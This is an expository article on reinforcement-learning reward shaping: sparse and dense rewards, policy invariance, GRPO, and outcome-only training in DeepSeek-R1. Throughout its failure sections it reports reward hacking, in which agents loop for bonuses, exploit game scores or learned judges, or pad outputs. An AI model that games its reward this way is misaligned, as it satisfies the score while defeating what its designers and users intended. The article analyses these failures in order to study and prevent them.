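# Making sparse rewards denser without changing the behaviour they select

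## Sparse rewards and what "unchanged behaviour" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and large language models. Often the agent receives a reward only at the end of the task, such as when a chess program wins or loses, or when a checker accepts or rejects a final answer. Such an *outcome reward* gives *sparse* feedback, while *dense* feedback arrives at most steps. Designers can make a sparse reward denser by adding smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*, but these additions can change what the agent learns to do.

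### The basic quantities

An agent passes through a series of situations, or *states*, and in each state s it picks an *action* a. Its *policy* π(a|s) is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the environment moves to a new state s′ and pays a reward r, which may be zero. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the episode's rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

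G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions of three quantities based on the return. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π from the start of an episode. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest J, and there can be more than one.

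Language models fit the same scheme. For reasoning tasks, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), with the reward coming after the last token.

Many training methods adjust the policy's parameters θ by a *policy gradient*. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm then averages over them the quantity

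Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ

where Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more likely, and Gₜ sets how far to move in that direction. Actions that came before high returns become more probable. Subtracting V(sₜ) from Gₜ leaves the average of this quantity as it was and usually makes it less noisy, which is why most methods work with estimates of the advantage.

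GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets its advantage estimate without learning a value function. The model writes n answers to one prompt, a program checks each of them, and the algorithm compares every score with the rest of the group:

Âᵢ,ₜ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

In the version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), Rᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not. Training against such a correctness check is generally called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The token index t appears only on the left side of the formula, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

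Suppose one answer in eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If four of the eight were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the rarer result on prompts where most answers are right or most are wrong. If all eight answers fail, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing.

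### A ten-step corridor

An agent starts in a corridor, ten steps from a goal on its right. The corridor also extends to the left of the start, and each move takes the agent one step left or right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects its reward on the tenth move, after nine discounts, for a return of 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. One that steps left first and then walks straight there needs twelve moves and gets 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, the advantage of stepping left at the start is therefore about −0.018. This small gap is due entirely to the discount. Murphy works through a similar one-dimensional grid and finds that with γ = 1 both moves are worth the same everywhere, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. With γ = 0, only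 the last step before the goal has any value.

An untrained agent that picks left or right at random has a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, chance of walking straight to the goal. If episodes stop after ten moves, this is the only way it can succeed. With a hundred moves, it would reach the goal in roughly a third of episodes, by a route with many detours.

### Three difficulties

Sparse reward causes at least three problems, although people often speak of it as one. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

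The most basic problem is *exploration*, because the agent may never reach the reward. In the corridor with a ten-move limit, a GRPO group of eight random attempts contains no success 99.2 per cent of the time. Such a group has no reward to divide among the moves, so a better way of dividing it cannot help.

In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a small model that separates this problem from the lateness of the reward. Their agent chooses a sequence of velocities and receives most of its reward for finishing close to a target. When the agent starts well outside the target's effective width (the target's own size plus the spread of the agent's random exploration), learning time grows exponentially with the square of the starting distance. It also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but hardly depends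 on the number of time steps. The only effect of rewarding mainly the endpoint is that the agent learns to hit the target before it learns to straighten its path, which it then does quickly.

The result is good evidence that rarely hitting the reward can be far worse than receiving it late, though the model makes late rewards easy to learn from. The endpoint is the sum of all the moves, so each move contributes to it in the same way. The equations also follow the average update, which removes sampling noise. Adding time steps to the model only divides the same trip into smaller moves, whereas each extra step in the corridor halves the chance of a straight walk.

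Once a reward arrives, the agent must work out how much each action contributed to it, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose the random agent reaches the goal on its fortieth move. It must have gone right 25 times and left 15 times. An update that treats all the moves of an episode alike, as GRPO's does, makes the 15 wrong moves to the left more likely, along with the 25 moves to the right. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as distinguishing outcomes caused by informed decisions from those due to luck. Its example is a tiny environment in which the first action alone determines the outcome, so every later action on a successful run precedes the reward without influencing it.

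The problem is much larger in language models. Zhang puts a typical answer at about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. In one reported software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of sound later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

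More frequent rewards do not by themselves make credit assignment easier. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) imagine adding a constant c to the reward at every step, which makes the reward as dense as possible but gives the agent no new information about which actions matter. They propose measuring *information sparsity* instead, based on how much the choice of action in a state reveals, on average, about the return that follows. When this information is close to zero for the policies an agent starts with, credit assignment is hard even if rewards are frequent.

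Their example also needs a condition. Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the optimal policy if every episode has the same length. In the corridor, however, reaching the goal ends the episode, so with any c above about 0.0101, never reaching the goal would give a higher return.

The remaining difficulty is *variance*. An algorithm estimates its update from a limited number of episodes, and when rewards are rare, the estimate depends on a handful of them. Ten thousand ten-move episodes by the random agent contain about ten successes, give or take three, so the estimated success rate is still uncertain by about a third.

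The problems of variance and credit assignment overlap. Averaged over infinitely many episodes, the policy gradient already weights each action by its true advantage, so the undeserved credit for those 15 left moves cancels out. Better credit assignment estimates the same average from fewer episodes. Exploration is a different problem in practice, because there may be no successful episode to average over.

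### A correct reward can be a poor teacher

A reward is *eval-correct* if it scores finished behaviour correctly, regardless of how well it works as a training signal. The corridor's reward is eval-correct because the agent receives it only for reaching the goal, and discounting gives quick arrivals a higher score than slow ones. But a random agent learns almost nothing from it. Murphy makes the general point: "Even if the reward function is correct, optimizing it is not always easy."

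*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for language models. It distinguishes a reward's accuracy, which is the share of pairs of outputs that it puts in the right order, from its *reward variance*, which is how widely its scores spread over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. (This variance is unrelated to the noise in updates described above, which the proofs assume is absent.) The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance, whatever the accuracy. If nearly everything the model writes gets nearly the same score, the slope that training climbs is almost flat. The variance of success is about 0.001 for the random agent in the ten-move corridor and 0.25 for an agent that succeeds half the time.

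Razin and colleagues showed the effect at modest scale by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a strong existing reward model standing in for the true reward. They compared this reward with several substitutes. One substitute ranked every pair of outputs correctly but squeezed the scores together, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. Five others were learned rewards that ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of the model's own output pairs correctly, but their scores had a variance of 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.26 for the true reward. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

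The lead did not last in longer training on a learned reward. The true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of *reward hacking*, in which the model earns a high score in a way that fails the purpose of the score. So correctness still matters for where training ends up. The speed of training depends on the combination of the reward and the current policy. Razin and colleagues also show that which of two rewards works better can change with the starting model.

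### Four strengths of "unchanged"

Shaping adds a further reward F to the original reward R, usually at intermediate steps, and is meant to speed up learning while keeping the correct target. Work on training language models from human feedback also uses "reward shaping" to mean rescaling a single final score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, passes the score through an S-shaped function that keeps it within bounds. This can steady training, but it doesn't make the reward denser, because the score still arrives only once.

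Whether adding F leaves the target unchanged depends on what has to stay the same. "Unchanged" has four common meanings, from the most formal to the most practical.

1. The same optimal policies. A policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R. The technical name is *policy invariance*.
2. The same ranking of all policies. For any two policies, good or bad, R + F and R agree on which has the higher expected return.
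3. The same expected update. At every setting of the parameters, the policy gradient averaged over all possible episodes is the same with F as without it.
4. The same behaviour reached by actual training. With the algorithm, the noise and the budget at hand, training on R + F produces the behaviour that training on R would reach if it had long enough.

If the ranking of policies is unchanged, so are the optimal policies, since those are the ones ranked highest. But the optimal policies can stay the same even when the ranking changes. For example, in a single choice among three actions worth 3, 2 and 1, if F subtracts 1 from the second and adds 1 to the third, the first action is still the best but the other two swap places.

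However, that F is safe only for some action values. If the actions had been worth 3, 2 and 2.5, the same F would have made the third one best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that if F keeps the optimal policies for every possible original reward, it also keeps the whole ranking. The two readings therefore differ only for an F that a designer has fitted to one particular reward.

Training often stops short of the optimum, so it may also be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the three-action example, an agent that never finds the best action would settle for the third instead of the second.

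Which changes to a reward keep the full ranking? *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates an exact answer. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes:

- multiplication by a positive constant
- moving reward among the possible next states of an action without altering the action's average reward
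- potential-based shaping, in which F is the discounted change in some function of the state

Each of these at most multiplies J by a positive constant and adds another constant. An unchanged ranking therefore means the true gradient keeps its direction, though its length may change. For example, doubling every reward keeps the ranking and doubles the update.

Conversely, if adding F leaves the gradient of J unchanged at every setting of the parameters, then J with F and J without it differ only by a constant, so the policies that the network can represent keep the same ranking and the same optimum. This argument requires the update to be the true gradient of expected return. But Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, point out that the popular form of the policy gradient given above leaves out a discount factor and is not the gradient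 of any function.

None of the three formal properties guarantees the fourth. Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. With a finite number of episodes, one agent may then find the goal while another with the same average update does not. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) adds that choices such as network architecture and exploration method keep real agents from reaching the true optimum in reasonable time. Even agents that converge on the same policy behave differently during training, as *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes, and if training stops early, they keep the behaviour they have at that point.

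The same trained behaviour also doesn't imply any of the formal properties. For example, adding a second prize, worth 5, a hundred steps to the left of the corridor's start changes the optimal policy to going left, because walking to the prize yields 5 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 1.85, about twice what the original goal yields. But if training episodes last only fifty moves, no agent will reach the prize, and every agent that learns anything will still learn to walk right.

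## How an added reward changes what training selects

The second prize in the last example was too far away for training to find. Designers usually put an added reward close to where the agent already goes, because that is where it can help, but this means training will also find any flaw in it. Most documented failures come from additions that reward the agent for going in circles, make a longer or shorter episode worthwhile, or outweigh the original reward.

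### Cycles that pay

Suppose a designer adds 0.1 for every step towards the goal in the corridor and charges nothing for stepping back. An agent that walks straight to the goal now collects ten bonuses as well as the goal reward:

0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.96 + 0.91 = 1.87

An agent that steps forward and back for ever gets 0.1 on every second move:

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.99⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

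Looping easily earns the higher return. The best policy, worth about 5.41, is to walk nine steps, collecting a bonus on each, and then move back and forth in front of the goal without entering it. Its first nine moves are the same as those of a perfect run.

A much smaller bonus, about a fiftieth of the goal reward, has the same effect. From one step away, entering the goal earns 1 + b, where b is the bonus, and ends the episode. Shuttling from there yields 0.99b/(1 − 0.99²), or about 49.7b, which is more than 1 + b once b exceeds about 0.0205.

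A time limit changes the problem but doesn't remove it. If episodes stop after a hundred moves and the agent can see the clock, its best policy is to shuttle for most of the episode and enter the goal on the hundredth move, which would give it a success rate of 100 per cent.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a similar example without discounting. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 to the reward for every move in the right direction raises it to +2. A move back still earns −1, so each round trip gains 1. These gains never shrink, so enough round trips will outweigh the goal reward, however large it is.

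The example is a simplified version of a real experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

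Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to added rewards that are not potential-based, which roughly means that the agent does not lose by going back what it gained by going forward. In one case they cite, designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

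OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

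OpenAI added nothing to the boat game. Its researchers trained on the game's score because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which is a fair account of what targets do in a race. The boat loops as the bicycle did, but its training had no correct reward for a bonus to distort.

### Longer and shorter episodes

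An added reward can change which behaviour is optimal even if it doesn't reward any particular movement. The constant per-step reward in the previous section did this by making it worthwhile never to finish. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, warn more generally that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer runs and delayed endings. If a learned judge rewards a language model for each good step of a solution, the model can likewise get more reward by padding the solution.

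Penalties can instead favour ending the episode early. Designers often add a small penalty for each step to encourage speed. Suppose the corridor has a pit one step to the left of the start, which ends the episode with no reward. With a penalty of 0.11 per step, walking to the goal is worth 0.914 − 0.11 × 9.56 ≈ −0.14, while falling into the pit is worth −0.11. The optimal policy is therefore to fall into the pit at once. Without the pit, the same penalty would be harmless, because the agent could stop the penalties only by reaching the goal.

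### Bonuses that outweigh the original reward

If the agent can collect a bonus only once per episode, it gains nothing by looping, but the bonus can still delay it or keep it from the goal. Suppose the agent gets 1 the first time it touches a marker five steps to the left of the start. With no time limit, it will go to the marker, turn round and reach the goal on its twentieth move, for a return of 0.99⁴ + 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.79. This is ten moves later than if it had gone straight to the goal. If episodes stop after fifteen moves, however, the agent has time to reach only one of the two. The marker gives a return of 0.961 and the goal 0.914, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal.

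In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked experts to write rewards for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

One expert set the rewards as follows:

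- neither hungry nor thirsty: 1.0
- hungry but not thirsty: 0.3
- thirsty but not hungry: −0.35
- both: −1.0

The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking looks sensible, since drinking is a necessary step towards eating. At the water, the agent collects 0.3 on most steps. If it goes to the food, it risks becoming thirsty far from the water and losing 1.0 per step until it gets back.

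Whether a bonus is too large can depend on the layout. Another expert set the reward at 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1.0 for neither and −0.05 for both. With these rewards, the optimal policy was the right one when food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, which are farther apart, the optimal policy was again to remain hungry but not thirsty.

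### Exploration bonuses

An *exploration bonus*, also known as intrinsic motivation, rewards the agent for reaching any unfamiliar state, in the hope that one of these states leads to the real reward. It therefore addresses the exploration problem in particular. Unlike the bonuses described so far, it contains no hint from the designer about how to do the task.

Random Network Distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues published in 2019, is a widely used method for adding an exploration bonus. It feeds each observation to a neural network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to predict the first one's output. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for novel observations and shrinks as the second network trains on similar ones. If the bonus fades for all observations, the agent eventually receives only the original reward.

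The bonus doesn't always fade. The standard example is the "noisy TV". If the bonus measures how badly the agent predicts what it will see next, the agent can keep collecting it by watching a screen of random images, which never becomes predictable. In the corridor, watching a screen beside the start that gave 0.01 per step for ever would have a discounted return of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which is more than the 0.914 for walking to the goal.

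Danger can attract an agent in a similar way. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with RND collected the rewards they could reliably get, then kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull that could kill them. RND's developers called this "dancing with skulls". This is likely because dangerous situations are hard to stay in, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus.

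Even without such traps, a bonus that is too large can stop agents from learning a task they could learn from the plain reward alone. Wang and colleagues tested RND on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On the small 5×5 version, agents without a bonus succeeded in 99.8 per cent of episodes by the end of training. Agents with the RND bonus multiplied by 0.01 succeeded in 100 per cent, but multiplying it by 0.1 reduced success to 14.8 per cent, and by 0.5 to 4.5 per cent. On the larger 8×8 version, agents without a bonus succeeded in only 2.3 per cent of episodes, and none of the three bonus sizes got above 1 per cent. These results cover one task family, one training algorithm and three bonus sizes.

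### Rewards that people design

Textbooks on reinforcement learning advise designers to reward the outcome they want rather than a particular way of achieving it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that researchers often ignore this advice. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving and judged that 13 used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. These are reasonable hints about good driving, but they fail in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

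Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly with their authors' help. Eight used shaping. None of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the optimal policies unchanged, and only two acknowledged using it. One of these two reported that its racing cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

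Most of the eight also evaluated their trained agents without reporting the return, which makes failures hard to diagnose. A car may crash often because training fell short or because the reward makes crashing worthwhile.

Knox and colleagues therefore checked the rewards without training anything. They compared the return from driving well until crashing halfway to the destination with the return from staying safely parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, crashing had the higher return.

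They also calculated how often a car could crash under each reward and still score better than staying parked. Suppose staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 100 and crashing scores −10. A policy that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes does as well on average as staying parked when 100p − 10(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/11. Under this reward, a car that crashes on nine trips out of eleven scores better than one that never leaves. For the published rewards, the same calculation gives the distance per collision above which driving scores better than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

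One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Lenient penalties also have a practical purpose. If the penalty for crashing is too large, a beginner that crashes constantly may correctly learn not to move, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a better policy, or keep the true penalty fixed and temporarily train with a smaller one, raising it as the driving improves. The right size for the temporary penalty depends on the current policy, which is a good reason to keep it out of the task definition.

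They found no blatant loops like the boat's in these papers, and suspect that designers had already removed them while tuning the reward. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until training produced a satisfactory driver. This removes the failures a designer notices, but it can also fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, so the reward may fail when someone else trains on it for longer.

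Booth and colleagues studied how people design rewards by trial and error. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward this way. They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry Thirsty task. Shaping was unnecessary because any of the available algorithms could learn from the sparse true score, but 97 per cent of the participants shaped the reward anyway.

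To check the final rewards, the team computed a near-optimal policy for each one and compared its true score with the best achievable. This separates the quality of the reward from chance variation in training. The pass rate was 83 per cent with food and water in adjacent corners but only 47 per cent with them in opposite corners, so more than half of the participants had submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed in at least one layout. That failure rate is high for a game with four reward values to set, though the result comes from a single game and a one-hour session.

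The participants' comments suggest why. Most participants (83 per cent) chose reward values by ranking how good each state was, as did the expert whose agent drank endlessly. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A ranking doesn't account for how often the agent will visit each state, and both cycles that yield reward and overlong episodes depend on that frequency.

Trial and error also fitted rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. When trained on a reward that one of them discarded, the algorithm DDQN earned a total true score of about 138,000 over training, compared with about 1,000 on the reward that participant later submitted. This was not necessarily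 a mistake, because the participants were competing to submit the best combination of reward and algorithm, but it matters to anyone who reuses the reward or compares algorithms with it.

In a larger test, the team trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the average true score earned during training. Then they changed only the discount factor γ or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each average came from only ten training runs, and the resulting noise also lowers the correlation. But the largest differences persisted in a thousand further runs. For example, a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise, worked well with γ = 0.8 and badly with γ = 0.99.

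### Rewards that language models write

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward function. Wang and colleagues gave a model a description of the task, and it wrote a short Python program that computed the shaped reward at each step. They then trained agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Nine of the thirteen tasks were grid puzzles with sparse rewards, and the main tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

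Two kinds of failure recurred. In *reward flooding*, rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program for the 8×8 version of DoorKey gave 0.02 for each forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, as in the study, 0.02 on every step adds up to nearly 2, while the environment gives at most 1 for success. In the other kind, the program misused the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for the actions. Less often, the bonus was too small to guide the agent.

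Wang and colleagues tried to repair the rewards automatically. After a trial run of 500 episodes, a checker looked for warning signs, such as an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20 per cent. The language model then saw its old program, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version, for up to three rounds. These were the success rates at the end of full training on four of the tasks, averaged over ten runs:

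| Task | No shaping | Model's first reward | After repair | Reward by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The repaired rewards helped greatly on the first two tasks, where the agent must complete subgoals in order. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better on average without shaping than with it, including shaping by a person.

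The warnings probably helped less than they appear to in the table. When the model got only the numerical results and a request to improve, success fell to 68.6 per cent on DoorKey 8×8 and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, still without specific warnings, raised it to 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. In a stricter comparison, three models received the list and a full description of the environment before writing their first reward. Repair then changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The misuse of the environment also disappeared with the full description. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model about the task and common mistakes in advance.

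The checker also wrongly reported reward hacking in simulated running and hopping tasks. These tasks have no single moment of success, so it recorded a success rate of zero alongside an average reward of about 2,000 and reported hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Comparing shaped reward with success is a reliable check only when the measure of success is sound.

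Success rates also cannot show whether the optimum has moved, because an agent that collects bonuses until its last move and then enters the goal still has a perfect success rate. Wang and colleagues state that their repaired rewards do not guarantee policy invariance.

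## Training on the outcome reward alone

A designer can avoid all of these distortions by training on the outcome reward alone. If that reward is eval-correct, the intended behaviour earns the most, and the agent gains nothing by circling or stalling. The designer also has no bonus to tune and no judge to train. Learning may still be slow, but for language models scale can make up for much of that, because a model that solves a problem only occasionally will solve it many times if it makes enough attempts.

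### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes a version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. One reward came from a program that compared the model's answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran its code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags.

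At each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for these habits. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the same paper, puts the cost of this training at about $202,000 in rented computing time, excluding the base model.

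The starting accuracy matters a lot. If the model had a 15.6 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, all 16 attempts at a question would fail only 6.6 per cent of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true share is higher, but the model still had plenty of successes to learn from. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3 per cent after similar training, compared with 7.9 per cent for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

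DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken computing time and complicated the process. The researchers did use one to score helpfulness in general conversation, and in one run they report, its score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. In the final stage of R1's training, they used preference-based rewards like this one for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

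The R1 team also tried a process reward model (PRM), which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. They found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and impossible to keep the model from exploiting the judge. The PRM was good at choosing among finished answers, but its benefit in training did not justify the extra computation. They give no figures for these attempts and say the failures do not show that such methods cannot work. R1 is therefore much better evidence that outcome rewards can be enough than that step rewards fail.

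The outcome check must be sound, because an agent can exploit a flawed one, as the racing boat exploited its game's score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reliable checks are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and they regard scaling up pure reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

### The rewards DeepSeek added anyway

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the correctness check did not measure. When training R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency declined steadily without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

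The format and language rewards arrive at the end of an attempt, like the outcome reward, so they don't make feedback more frequent. But they can change which policy is best. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and perfect language consistency earns another 1. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and never mixes languages averages 1.80. One that is right 85 per cent of the time but writes a tenth of its words in another language averages 1.75, so training favours the less accurate model. DeepSeek accepted a small loss of accuracy because it wanted readable reasoning, which people prefer, as well as correct answers.

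GRPO can also magnify a small added reward. If all 16 attempts are wrong, the correctness reward is the same for all of them and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies any differences in the added reward. If half the attempts are 99 per cent in the target language and half are 97 per cent, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong. On questions that the model cannot yet solve, the update therefore depends only on the language reward.

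### Practice in 2026

Outcome rewards are still central to leading open-weight models, but developers usually combine them with other signals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different domains with GRPO. For tasks with easily verified results, it used rule-based checkers or test cases. For other tasks, the model being trained also graded whole attempts using a rubric, a written list of criteria. Length penalties, set differently for each reasoning mode, controlled how much the models wrote. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which gives feedback on every token. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage it had used for the previous version.

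Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can split a task among several sub-agents. Its training used temporary added rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) summarises as

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term is the outcome of the task. The second rewards real gains in speed from working in parallel, and the third rewards sub-agents for finishing their work. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that the model could not keep earning reward by starting needless sub-agents. Training therefore ends with the outcome reward alone, but the model may still keep some habits it learned earlier. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the result or measure how much each term helped.

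### Hidden step-level credit in GRPO

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that GRPO's update is identical to one that scores individual steps, even though GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Each step is a stretch of opening text that several attempts in a group share. Its score is the average outcome reward of those attempts, so no one has to train a judge.

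In their example, three of six attempts begin with the tokens JKL. These three earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other three earn 0.5 each. The group's mean reward is 0.417 and its standard deviation is 0.376, so GRPO gives the JKL attempts advantages of +1.550, −1.107 and −1.107. All three produce J, K and L in the same context, so for these tokens the gradient points in the same direction and the advantages add up to −0.664.

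If we score the step instead, we use the average reward after JKL, which is 0.333 and corresponds to an advantage of −0.221. Applying this advantage in each of the three attempts again gives a total of −0.664. The same argument applies to every shared stretch of text, so the two updates are equal.

The proof assumes that the algorithm makes one update per batch of attempts and gives every token equal weight. Neither assumption holds exactly for R1-Zero, whose training made 16 updates from each large batch and averaged the loss over attempts rather than tokens.

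The theorem regroups the terms of an existing sum, so it adds no information to the update. It shows undeserved credit cancelling out across attempts, as the first section noted for policy gradients in general. Within a group, this cancellation can happen only where attempts share text. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, every later token in it gets the same credit, whether it helped or not.

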